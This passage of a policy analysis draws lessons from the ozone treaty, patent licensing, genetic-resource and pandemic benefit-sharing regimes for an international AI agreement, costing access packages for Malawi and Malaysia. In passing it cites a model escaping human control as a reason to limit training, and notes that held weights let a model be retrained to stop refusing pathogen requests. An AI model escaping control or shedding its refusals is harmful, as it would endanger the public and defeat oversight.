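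The other $335 million is unspent money carried over. IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* records that the previous round, of just under $1 billion, was the largest ever. According to EIA, the United States complained that it was too high and predicted that the committee would approve little more than half. EIA sees the underspending as a missed opportunity. Either way, equal votes over spending don't stop donors from contributing less at the next round.

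### How far the ozone bargain fits AI

People usually judge the Montreal Protocol fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because the countries that had done most of the damage to the ozone layer phased out the chemicals first, paid for others to follow and accepted the same eventual limit. The NPT divides its members into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not, and this division lasts until the nuclear states decide to end it.

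That comparison is slightly unfair to the nuclear treaty. A ten-year delay makes sense for refrigerators, but letting each latecomer hold nuclear weapons for ten years would have been absurd. The ozone negotiators also had an easier job because cheap substitutes soon existed for most uses of CFCs, and giving up CFCs did little to weaken a country's military. The ozone treaty does allow exceptions for a few uses that are hard to replace, including solvents for making rocket engines, and these can run to 2040. Companies that had made CFCs could even profit from selling the substitutes.

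Open-weight and rented models can replace a home-built frontier model for many uses, but a government concerned with cyber defence may find them too weak or too easily withdrawn. Countries that needed substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals also depended on sellers, though less severely. Richer countries had to transfer the substitutes on "fair and most favourable" terms, yet Indian manufacturers complained in the 1990s about the price that patent holders asked for the technology to make HFC-134a, one of the main substitutes.

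Military value is the larger obstacle. Frontier AI helps with intelligence and cyberattacks, so a leading state that stops first may fear losing military advantage as well as sales. The same fear has kept the nuclear powers from fulfilling Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it is likely to hinder an AI agreement too. It will be weaker if leaders come to believe that the next generation of models also threatens them, because they would sacrifice less by giving up a weapon that might harm their own country.

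The sums also differ. Everything donors had paid into the Fund by 2019 would cover about two weeks of country C's hypothetical loss of $100 billion a year. An AI fund could be similar in size to the ozone fund if it covered only compliance costs, but it would have to be much larger to compensate for lost growth.

It is encouraging that few companies make advanced AI chips, just as a few made most of the world's CFCs, because in both cases governments can control supply without watching every user. But a secret training run leaves no trace like the one that let scientists detect secret CFC production by sampling the air.

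### Four lessons for a drafter

Latecomers could have extra time to comply with a shared quota of chips, or to organise paperwork that is hard for a poor country to complete quickly, but not to comply with a ceiling on dangerous training runs. The delay also has to be much shorter than ten years. If chips improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, one chip at the end of a ten-year delay could do the work of 59,049 (3¹⁰) of today's chips. Leaders might comply at once and latecomers three years later, with a limit per person in the meantime and a baseline taken from years already past.

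Funding should cover a defined cost, and poorer countries should have to comply only if it arrives. The ozone treaty has both features, but it lets donors end a suspension of duties by doing nothing. A drafter could improve on this by providing that, if the fund falls below an independent panel's estimate of need, the poorer countries' administrative duties stay suspended until majorities of both donors and poorer countries vote to restore them.

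The ozone committee's voting rule is worth copying almost word for word, but an AI treaty should apply it to the limit itself as well as to the fund. Members would have to reconsider which countries belong to each group. China and Bahrain sat on the developing countries' side of the ozone committee in 2025. If China did so in an AI treaty, a country with frontier AI companies would be voting as a latecomer. The rule's double majority would also make it harder to tighten a limit quickly, which is a drawback if a new danger appears.

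Finally, a promise by the leaders needs a specific target, a deadline and a penalty for missing it. The nuclear treaty's promise to pursue an end to the arms race "at an early date" is still unfulfilled after 58 years. An AI treaty could instead require each leading state to reduce its chip holdings to a stated share by 2030. If the leaders missed that deadline, the treaty could make them pay more into the fund each year until they complied, and stop them from replacing worn-out chips. This would be better than releasing latecomers from the treaty, because where the limit protects everyone, latecomers who exceeded it would endanger themselves too.

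## Learning from access rules for medicines, genetic resources and pathogens

The nuclear and ozone treaties offered latecomers something in return for giving up a technology. An AI agreement could also promise them a share of what a few companies hold exclusively, such as use of a frontier model. Governments have made similar promises about patented medicines, genetic material and dangerous viruses. Lawyers use the term "access and benefit-sharing" for rules that tie the use of a resource to a return for those who supplied it or went without it. One such scheme raises about $28 million a year and another has collected about $7,000 in total, so design evidently affects how much a scheme raises.

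### Medicines: a right to override patents

Since 1995, TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, has required members to grant patents of at least 20 years on almost every kind of invention, including medicines. Indian companies had legally copied foreign medicines since the 1970s, and India had until 2005 to change its law.

The agreement also lets a government authorise copies without the patent holder's consent, by issuing a compulsory licence. Article 31 sets out the procedure:

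1. The would-be maker asks the patent holder for a licence on reasonable commercial terms. The government can skip this step in an emergency.
2. If the holder refuses, the government licenses the copying for a limited purpose and period.
3. The maker pays the patent holder "adequate remuneration", often a royalty of a few per cent.
4. The maker sells mainly in the country that issued the licence.

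Using this right was politically risky at first. When South Africa passed a law in 1997 to make medicines cheaper, 39 drug companies sued and didn't drop the case until 2001. That November, WTO ministers meeting in Doha declared that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent members from taking measures to protect public health", and that each country could choose its own grounds for a licence. The United States was in a weak position to object, because a few weeks earlier it had threatened to override Bayer's patent on an anthrax drug.

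The right to override patents has worked for countries with drug industries. In 2007 Brazil overrode Merck's patent on the HIV drug efavirenz and imported Indian copies at about $0.45 a pill instead of $1.59. In 2012 India licensed a generic version of a cancer drug, which cut the price from about 280,000 rupees a month to 8,800, with a 6% royalty for the patent holder. Brazil had also won price cuts on other HIV drugs just by preparing to make them itself.

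A country without drug factories can't make that threat, and the fourth step stopped it from relying on a factory abroad. WTO members added an export route in 2003, now Article 31bis, and only one country has ever completed a purchase through it. In July 2007 Rwanda notified the WTO that it wanted 260,000 packs of a combined HIV tablet from Apotex, a Canadian company. Canada licensed exactly that amount, or 15.6 million tablets. Apotex had to mark them so that nobody could resell them elsewhere, and publish details of each shipment. The tablets arrived in 2008 and 2009. At two a day they would treat

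15,600,000 ÷ (2 × 365) ≈ 21,400 people for a year

Apotex said it wouldn't go through the process again unless Canada simplified it. In 2021 Bolivia tried to buy 15 million Covid vaccine doses from another Canadian company, which never obtained a licence.

Defenders of Article 31bis reply that few countries needed it, because they could buy Indian copies of medicines that had no patent in India. This is largely true of older HIV drugs, but less true of drugs invented since India began granting patents on medicines.

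In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed that WTO members suspend patents, trade secrets and other protections for Covid vaccines, tests and treatments. In June 2022, ministers accepted a much narrower decision, which lets eligible developing countries license the production of Covid vaccines for five years and export any share of the output to one another. It doesn't oblige companies to disclose trade secrets, and members never agreed to extend it to tests and treatments. By June 2022 the world already had more vaccine than it could use, and no country is known to have made any under the decision.

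Patents were not the only obstacle. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its Covid patents during the pandemic, but it kept its manufacturing methods secret. Afrigen, a Cape Town company working with the World Health Organization (WHO), had to develop its own version of the vaccine from public information. It made its first small batches in early 2022, too late to matter much.

A treaty clause giving Malawi the right to copy a frontier model's design would probably fail in the same way, because Malawi would still need the chips and engineers to train the model. A copy of the trained weights would be more useful, since running a model takes far fewer of both than training one.

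### Genetic resources: permission for each use

A drug company can patent a medicine derived from a plant that grows only in Madagascar. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognised each state's sovereign rights over its genetic resources, and the 2010 Nagoya Protocol set out how states can use those rights to claim a share of the proceeds.

A researcher who wants a sample explains the purpose of the research to the source country and obtains its consent. The researcher and the provider then agree on terms, which may include a fee, royalties, training or joint research. The source country issues a permit, and the researcher's home country is supposed to check that its laboratories and companies have one. The United States never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, so it has no duty to check.

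These contracts have led to training and research partnerships, but large payments are rare. The two sides have to settle a price before anybody knows whether the sample is worth anything, and most samples aren't. The provider can end up with little, as the San people of southern Africa did under an older agreement. They had long chewed a succulent called hoodia to suppress hunger, and a South African research council patented the active ingredient without asking them. In 2003 the council agreed to give them 6% of its royalties, but Unilever gave up on its hoodia product in 2008, so there was very little to share.

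South Africa has done better with a flat charge. Under a 2019 agreement, rooibos tea processors pay 1.5% of the farm price to Khoi and San communities, whose knowledge of the plant the industry had used. The first annual payment came to about 12 million rand, or roughly $700,000. Nobody has to prove which company used which knowledge, and the few large processors can't easily hide how much tea they buy.

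The Nagoya Protocol has a larger gap because biologists routinely publish genetic sequences, so a company can download one and synthesise the gene without asking for a sample. States disagree about whether the protocol, which was written for physical material, covers this. Makowska-Curran (2026), in *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, accepts that open databases are essential for science but points out that they let companies profit from other countries' genetic heritage with no obligation to share the returns.

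### The Cali Fund

CBD members tried to close the gap with the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025. It drops permission altogether and asks for money from companies in industries that use sequence data, such as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics and plant breeding. According to the Cali Fund's *2025 Annual Narrative Progress Report* (2026), a company should pay if its three-year averages exceed at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The indicative rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. A company that only just passed the sales and profit thresholds would owe the same amount either way:

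0.1% × $50 million = 1% × $5 million = $50,000

The Cali Fund's designers had mentioned $1 billion a year. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that it had received $7,085 from three companies by 20 October 2026. That is about a seventh of what that one company would owe. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) lists a single deposit of $1,000, $7 in interest and a $10 fee for 2025, and the fund had paid nothing out.

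The main reason is that payment is voluntary. A company that pays gains no advantage over a competitor that doesn't, and one campaigner told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that no country has a law to encourage payment or is even discussing one. IDDRI's *COP16*, an analysis by a French think tank, adds that companies can easily claim not to use sequence data at all. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend their money, and whether its certificates will protect them from having to pay again under national law. The pharmaceutical industry's federation says that the fund overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how companies use the data. Some of these objections may be excuses, but the fear of paying twice is reasonable.

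Governments reviewed the fund at a conference in Yerevan in October 2026, where they approved all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The president's draft decision on sequence data, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, keeps the same indicative rates and leaves the harder questions to a working group, which would report to the next conference in 2028. Under the draft, half the money would go to developing countries and other eligible states. Of that half, 20% would be shared equally, 10% weighted towards lower incomes and 70% allocated by a biodiversity index. The other half would go to indigenous peoples and local communities. The fund could use this formula only once it held $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received.

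An AI fund could easily end up underfunded too. Negotiators can agree on generous rates and a fair formula because nobody has to pay yet.

### How Indonesia changed the rules for influenza

Since 1952, laboratories around the world have sent influenza samples to a network that WHO coordinates. The network picks strains for vaccines and passes them to manufacturers, which sell the vaccines mostly to countries that can afford them.

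In the mid-2000s Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. It sent samples to the network, then learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without Indonesia's permission. Indonesia expected to be among the last countries to get that vaccine. In early 2007 its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped the routine sharing of samples and claimed sovereign rights over the viruses, citing the CBD.

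Critics called Indonesia's refusal to share samples reckless, and they were right that it could delay the discovery of a pandemic and lead to deaths everywhere, including in Indonesia. But under the old arrangement Indonesia helped warn the world and could expect little protection in return, so it lost less by refusing than most countries would have. That made its refusal believable, and after four years of talks the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

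The framework obtains benefits in two ways:

- **A contract for samples.** A vaccine maker outside the network signs a standard contract with WHO before it receives pandemic flu material. It chooses at least two commitments from a list of six, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the line, reserving at least 10% at affordable prices, or licensing manufacturers in developing countries.
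- **An annual payment.** Companies that use the network together pay half its running costs, which WHO put at $56.5 million in 2010. That comes to about $28 million a year, and companies paid more than $200 million in the first decade.

The payments have built up laboratories and surveillance in poorer countries. The vaccine commitments remain untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. A government could also block exports from a vaccine factory in its country, as India did with Covid vaccines in 2021.

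The influenza payments succeeded where the Cali Fund failed, although neither rate is high. WHO deals with a few dozen companies and knows which of them use the network. More importantly, flu viruses change, so vaccine makers need new strains every year, whereas someone who has downloaded a plant's genome never needs to download it again.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

Without an advance contract for sharing Covid vaccines, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. The agreement extends the influenza model to other dangerous pathogens.

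Participating manufacturers would sign contracts to make 20% of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO in a pandemic. They would donate at least half of this and sell the rest at affordable prices. WHO would receive its share of each batch as it was produced, so it wouldn't have to wait for richer customers to be supplied first. It would distribute the products according to risk and need.

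The Pandemic Agreement's rules for sharing pathogens and benefits don't apply yet. Negotiators left the details to an annex, and countries can't sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts that annex. Talks began in July 2025 and were due to finish before the Assembly met in May 2026. On 1 May, WHO (2026) announced that countries needed more time. The Assembly gave them until its 2027 meeting, or an earlier special session, according to the Pan American Health Organization. The ninth round of talks, in November 2026, also ended without an annex, and members said they still aimed to finish by May 2027, as WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports.

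The dispute is mostly about whether countries should have to hand over pathogens before the benefits are secure. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the "federated model" that African governments want, in which samples and data would stay in the country or region they came from. A manufacturer would sign one agreement there for access to the data and another with WHO for the benefits. Algeria, speaking for the African group, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience". Pakistan, Brazil, Indonesia and other developing countries also pressed for work on the text of the manufacturers' contracts, according to TWN. They have good reason to want the wording first, because they have seen how vague promises turn out.

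Other disputes sound technical but affect who pays. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September countries were still discussing which pathogens to cover, whether to exclude influenza, and which laboratories and sequence databases could take part.

Sequence data weakens the suppliers' position here too. Some negotiators argue that manufacturers can get the sequences anyway. Pakistan replies that a sequence being available somewhere doesn't guarantee timely, lawful and traceable access to it. Pakistan has a point about the many outbreaks that nobody outside the affected country has sequenced yet. But Chinese scientists published the Covid virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days without a sample. A supplier may therefore lose its leverage once somebody publishes the sequence.

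Holding out is also risky, because if a pandemic began before countries had completed the annex and put the agreement into force, manufacturers would owe poorer countries nothing under it. The African group is accepting that risk in the hope of a better contract later.

### What made companies pay

| Regime | What triggers the benefit | Who owes it | Fixed in advance? | Leverage of the weaker side |
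|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPS compulsory licence | A government's decision to license | The patent holder must tolerate copies, for a royalty | No | Being able to make or import copies |
| Nagoya Protocol | Access to a physical sample | The user, by contract | No | Refusing the sample |
| Cali Fund | Commercial use of sequence data | Larger companies, voluntarily | The rate is, the duty isn't | Almost none |
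| Influenza framework | Receiving samples or using the network | Vaccine makers and other users | Yes | New strains every year |
| Pandemic Agreement | A pandemic emergency | Manufacturers that sign contracts | Shares yes, contracts not yet | Samples, early data and consent to the annex |

Setting a benefit in advance helps only if the company needs something from the other side when the benefit is due. The Cali Fund has published rates but receives almost nothing. Under the influenza framework, a manufacturer is asked to sign when it wants the virus, which is a much better time to ask than after it has a vaccine to sell.

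The TRIPS route doesn't depend on such a moment, because the government takes the right it wants. But the route requires industrial capacity, which most latecomers lack.

### What latecomers supply to AI

Indonesia's position in 2007 was strong because it had something that vaccine makers needed repeatedly, couldn't easily get elsewhere and couldn't copy from a database. Latecomers contribute a good deal to AI, but little of it meets all three conditions.

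Text is the nearest equivalent to genetic data, and it has the same weakness. Developers have already copied most of what is on the public internet, and no country can remove it from a trained model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and therefore hard to control, whereas suppliers can physically withhold chips, which come from a highly concentrated industry. They use this difference to explain why governments regulate compute, but it also explains why bargaining over AI is so uneven. The leading countries control chips, the easiest input to withhold, while latecomers have supplied text, which is one of the hardest.

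New data gives countries a little more bargaining power. Companies may want recordings of spoken Hausa or medical scans from Indian hospitals, and a government can set terms for those. But a billion tokens of Chichewa would make up only one part in 15,000 of a 15-trillion-token training set, so a developer could do without them. If Malawi withheld the text, Malawians would lose the most, because the model would handle their language badly.

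Latecomers also supply workers who label images, grade answers and write examples for models to learn from. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that this market was worth $5 billion in 2023, and note that companies outsource much of the work to developing countries because wages are lower. TIME reported that year that an outsourcing firm in Kenya had paid workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text for OpenAI. Developers need this work repeatedly, which should give the workers some bargaining power, but a company can move a contract from Nairobi to Manila in weeks, and developers are also investing in ways to produce training data with less human involvement. So although the workers have a strong claim to better pay, their governments can't gain much by threatening a boycott.

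Minerals look more promising. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and in 2025 it suspended exports, then replaced the suspension with quotas. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2020 to make companies build smelters at home, and many did. The European Union won a WTO case against the ban in 2022, but Indonesia appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear appeals. The gap in trade law that protects the United States thus helped a developing country in this case.

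Both metals, however, go mainly into batteries and steel, so withholding them would hurt carmakers and builders long before it affected an AI laboratory. Chips contain small amounts of many materials, which companies can stockpile. China's controls on gallium and rare earths were a more serious threat because China also refines most of the world's supply. A latecomer that only mines ore therefore has less bargaining power than its share of the mining suggests.

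A country can also refuse access to its market, though that threat is far more effective from China or India than from Malawi. A regional bloc could set common conditions for selling AI in all its member countries, but the members would have to be willing to go without the product. Going without becomes harder as hospitals and banks come to rely on it, even though the market is then worth more to the seller.

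Of the things latecomer nations can offer, consent to limits on AI is most like Indonesia's virus samples. If a treaty has to cover every place where a dangerous model could be trained, the leading AI nations need cooperation that they can't copy or buy elsewhere. For example, only Malaysia can lawfully inspect a building in Johor or open Malaysian customs records. The leading nations also need this cooperation year after year, much as vaccine makers need new strains.

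This leverage is limited and very unequal. Leading countries can pressure a country that refuses by cutting off its chips, whereas nobody could make Indonesia's viruses useless. A threat to refuse would also be hard to believe from a government that thinks the danger is real, because its own people would be at risk. The threat is more credible if the treaty offers that country little protection or benefit, which gives the leading countries a practical reason to offer more.

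The concessions a country can ask for in return for joining a treaty will depend largely on the data centres it could host if it stayed out. That favours Malaysia, whereas US negotiators could leave Malawi out of the first treaty without much worry. Malawi would do better to negotiate as part of the African group, alongside South Africa and Nigeria, because a treaty would eventually have to cover those two countries' data centres.

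## Writing terms of access into an AI agreement

A country that accepts a limit on AI, or opens its data centres to inspectors, can ask for access to AI in return. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort what leading countries could share into three groups: the resources for building AI, the use of finished models, and the money AI earns. In practice, there are six main offers, listed here roughly by how much control passes to the recipient.

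| Offer | Rough cost | Security risk | How easily the supplier can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | $18 a month for a moderate user, at January 2025 prices | Fairly low, since the supplier can watch for misuse | Within hours |
| Reserved compute in a foreign data centre | $17.5 million a year for 1,000 H100s at $2 an hour | Moderate, since a customer could train a forbidden model | Within hours |
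| Money | Whatever the parties agree | Low, though money can buy chips | At the next payment |
| Training of people | Perhaps tens of thousands of dollars per engineer | Low to moderate | Only for future trainees |
| Model weights | Almost nothing to copy, but the owner loses sales | High if the model is dangerous | Never |
| A share in a joint laboratory | Hundreds of millions of dollars for each large model | Depends on what members may take home | The host country can shut members out |

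The last two rows could go in either order. Of these offers, only a joint laboratory lets its members help decide which models it builds. But a country that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them after a quarrel with the supplier.

### What each offer gives a latecomer

Use of a model is the quickest benefit to deliver, but it can still be unaffordable. The $18 in the table, which buys a million tokens of questions and a million of answers, was about 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Suppliers could charge less in poor countries, as streaming services do, but customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Contracts with hospitals and schools largely avoid this problem because the supplier knows who is buying.

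Dennis and colleagues take seriously the objection that markets will spread these benefits anyway. At the start of 2025, ChatGPT was already available in all but seven UN member states, and prices were falling fast. An agreement should therefore count access as a benefit only if the country couldn't already buy it.

Reserved compute lets local engineers adapt models or train small ones. The foreign provider can check what kind of work its machines are doing, which helps with security but leaves the provider in control. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* recommends that customers be able to move their work to another provider. Without that condition, a country could save money for a few years and then find it very expensive to switch.

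Money is the most flexible offer, because a government can spend it on power lines if it needs those more than AI. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away a share of any enormous future profits. Another would have a public body buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people around the world. Voluntary profit-sharing promises are fragile. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for its non-profit parent, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

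A supplier cannot take back the skills people gain through training, but those people may move abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. An offer of training should therefore come with jobs for the trainees in their own country.

A joint laboratory would matter most under a treaty that banned everyone else from building large models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several such plans. In one, a single international laboratory would build all models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Countries without a share in the laboratory would have no other lawful source of new large models. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the laboratory could license a body in each country to offer its model there or adapt it to local needs. *International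 Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a less restrictive version, an international partnership that would develop or buy advanced AI and distribute it to countries that markets serve badly.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* estimates that training one large language model costs $300–400 million. Split equally among forty members, that would be at most $10 million each. Many latecomers could afford that, though a laboratory would also have to pay for buildings, salaries and many failed experiments.

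### What people are owed without a bargain

Sastry and colleagues note that benefit sharing often works as a "deal", in which each side supplies something the other wants. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five grounds for their view that even people with nothing to trade have a claim to benefit:

1. **Human rights.** People have a right to essentials such as food and health care, and technology is often the best practical way to provide them.
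2. **Squandered potential.** Developers who can greatly improve many lives at a small cost to themselves have good reason to do so.
3. **Birthplace.** It is unfair that people's prospects depend so heavily on where they were born, and technology can narrow the difference.
4. **Shared knowledge.** Inventors build on centuries of other people's work, and AI companies also use labour and data from all over the world, so they owe something back.
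5. **Economic rules.** Unfair trade rules and the exploitation of resources have kept many people poor, and sharing technology can partly make up for it.

Inventors may reply that they deserve a reward for their effort. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree, and reject only the idea that inventors may keep all the benefit. It is harder to say how much everyone else should get. The argument from shared knowledge favours Kenyan data labellers and Indian universities, while the argument from human rights favours the hungriest people. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list considerations that affect the amount but give no formula.

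They also leave open how companies and governments should meet the claim. Free models, subsidies, shared profits or ordinary sales could all be enough if people can afford the price. Both authors work at Google DeepMind, and an AI company benefits from the idea that selling its product might fulfill its duty, although they doubt that markets alone will be enough. But they count something as a benefit only if a person is actually in a position to enjoy it, which rules out a free subscription for a clinic without electricity.

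If leading states already owe people basic access to AI, they can't fairly make it conditional on those people's governments signing the agreement. A drafter can guarantee everyone basic use of good models and attach conditions only to extra benefits, such as reserved chips. The argument for basic access supports a claim to benefit from a technology rather than to possess it, so it doesn't entitle anyone to a dangerous model's weights.

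Dennis and colleagues warn of a related kind of coercion, in which a leading state restricts a technology that was spreading through ordinary trade, then offers to ease the restriction in return for concessions. A latecomer can guard against this by comparing any package with what it could buy before the restriction, rather than with having no access.

### What governments offer now

States may share AI to help poor countries grow, to let them control their own technology, or to serve their own interests. Dennis and colleagues expect these motives to conflict. A state that wants influence will prefer benefits it can withdraw, even though a recipient seeking independence would rather have ones it can keep.

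The American programme is mainly a way to sell American technology. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies to export complete packages of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) US diplomats will offer foreign governments a "menu" of these packages. Chosen packages get faster export-licence reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply with single deals. Stan mentions no grants for buyers and no guaranteed quantity, price or length of supply.

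In the same week, as Johnson reported, the department announced that chips for five more countries would need a licence. A Malaysian buyer that chooses an American package may therefore get through the new American licensing requirement more quickly. This comes close to the coercion that Dennis and colleagues describe, although there is also a security reason for requiring the licence in Malaysia's case.

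*It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the programme must do more than approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Poor countries have even less reason to value what the US has offered. A State Department scheme to speed up trade in AI-related goods is for American allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export bank authorised only about $8 million to help countries buy American AI. A US partnership announced in 2024 pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries.

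China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Indonesia, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed the agreement creating it on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping presenting it as an answer to the Global South's call. The announcement doesn't specify a budget or an amount of compute for members. So far, China's open-weight models have probably helped latecomers more than the organisation has. Membership may still help in bargaining, since Indonesia joined four months before Washington put it on the list of five.

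The UN's help is open to countries whether or not they accept a limit, but it has attracted little money. By July more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-backed training network, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres also said he would soon present recommendations for the Global Fund for AI, the same article reports. He had asked for $3 billion in February. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that Guterres is stepping down after ten years. The fund-raising will therefore fall mainly to his successor.

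American support looks unlikely. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

None of these announcements gives a country a remedy if the promised help doesn't arrive.

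### When useful access is also dangerous

The access that would give a latecomer the most independence may also spread the danger the limit is meant to prevent. How serious this conflict is depends on the danger.

If governments limit training because a larger model might escape human control, giving a country the weights of an existing, well-tested model adds little to that danger, while giving it a huge computing cluster adds a lot. If they fear that terrorists will use an existing model to design a virus, the weights are the worst thing to share, because whoever holds them can retrain the model to stop refusing such requests. A monitored cluster is comparatively safe in that case. If a treaty doesn't specify which danger it addresses, governments will probably withhold both.

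Sharing can also affect competition between countries. Dennis and colleagues note that a country promised a good share of the benefits has less reason to race. But in some models of AI competition, sharing the technology itself can encourage a country to race by giving it a chance of winning. This is a reasonable worry about a well-equipped rival, but shared technology is very unlikely to give Malawi such a chance.

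One partial answer is **a supervised facility on the recipient's soil**. It could work like this:

1. The supplier installs its model on tamper-resistant chips of the kind Aarne and Petrie propose, which hide the weights.
2. The recipient runs the building, and its questions and data stay in the country.
3. Inspectors from both sides check the seals on the machines.
4. The supplier, the recipient and an international agency each hold a key, and any two of them can shut the model down.

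The supplier then can't cut off the recipient by itself, and the recipient can't by itself block the shutdown of a model that turns out to be dangerous. The weak point is the hardware, which Dennis and colleagues say still needs substantial research. The host would also have years of physical access to attack it. If outsiders can't see the questions, they won't know when somebody asks how to make a pathogen. Filters inside the facility would have to catch such requests, so this arrangement suits moderately risky models better than the most dangerous ones.

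Another term is **a guarantee against arbitrary cut-off**. The agreement would list the permitted grounds, such as serious misuse or an attempt to steal the weights, and require 90 days' notice. A supplier could suspend access immediately in an emergency, but the suspension would lapse after 14 days unless an independent panel confirmed it. The guarantee has to bind the supplier's government as well as the company, because the US government ordered the cut-off of June 2026. No court could force a powerful state to restore access, so the supplier's government should deposit money in advance with a neutral bank, which would pay the recipient after a breach.

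**Delayed release** would let a country have a model's weights once an equally capable open-weight model was available. The additional risk would be small, because a terrorist could already download the other model. At present the wait would be some months. But if the treaty stopped companies from training new open models, an equally capable one might never appear.

### A package for Malawi and one for Malaysia

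Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires every member to keep records of its chips and admit inspectors. Malawi and Malaysia might each ask for a five-year package. The quantities below are illustrative.

| Term | Malawi | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models | A million tokens of questions and a million of answers a month for each of 50,000 health workers and teachers | A supervised facility with 2,000 H100s, running a recent frontier model for hospitals and cyber defence |
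| Compute | 64 H100s, as a gift | A right for Malaysian-owned firms to buy 50,000 H100s a year, within the country's share of any global cap |
| Money | $30 million for power, phones and internet at 2,000 clinics and schools | $20 million a year for customs checks and inspections |
| People | Training for 100 technicians a year, with jobs at home | 50 posts in a joint laboratory |
| Trigger | Inspection duties start 90 days after an auditor finds 80% of the sites working | Inspections and chip deliveries start together; a licence application unanswered after 30 days counts as approved |
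| Remedy | The deposit pays 125% of the value of any missing service, and record-keeping duties stop until it resumes | The deposit pays for lost rent, missing chips carry over to the next year, and firms may buy from other suppliers |

Neither remedy releases a country from the ban on large training runs.

Malawi's model use would cost $10.8 million a year (50,000 × $18 × 12), or $54 million over five years. Adding the $30 million for equipment, about $5 million for a small data centre and $7.5 million for training brings the total to $96.5 million, or roughly 90 cents per Malawian per year. This package for one small country would use nearly all of the $100 million in the American pledge of 2024.

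The 64 chips pose little danger. Running for a whole year at 40% of peak speed, they would complete about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is still below the ceiling. They would also give Malawi a fallback if the foreign supplier withdrew. Answering a question takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so running a 70-billion-parameter open model for all 50,000 people would take

2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹¹ = 1.4 × 10²² FLOP a month

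In theory, that is about a fifth of the chips' capacity, which leaves room for busy hours. The answers might be worse than the foreign model's, but the clinics could stay online.

The package could still fail in several ways. An auditor might count 1,600 clinics and schools as connected even if nobody there uses the model because its Chichewa is poor, so the test should measure completed tasks rather than connections. Donors might fund the package by cutting other health aid, which would leave Malawi with very little gain. When the five years end, the health and education ministries could face a bill of $10.8 million a year that they can't pay, unless the subsidy tapers off or prices have fallen sharply. With only 64 advanced chips, Malawi would also gain no leverage by suspending record-keeping, so its real protection is the deposit, which should hold at least a full year's payments.

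Malaysia's right to buy 50,000 chips a year would cost the suppliers nothing. At $30,000 each, the sales would be worth $1.5 billion a year. Malaysia could buy as many chips each year as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed it in total through the end of 2027. But 50,000 H100s running together could reach the treaty's ceiling in about 14 hours, so monthly inspections would be too infrequent to catch this. Operators would have to keep continuous records of large jobs, which some of their customers would dislike.

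A deposit protects Malaysia against delays but not against a real embargo. If 10,000 chips arrived three months late, operators would lose about

10,000 × 2,190 hours × $2 ≈ $44 million

in rent. If a whole year's chips never came, the loss could reach $876 million in the first year. A leading state might willingly forfeit a $100 million deposit to keep chips away from a country it had come to distrust.

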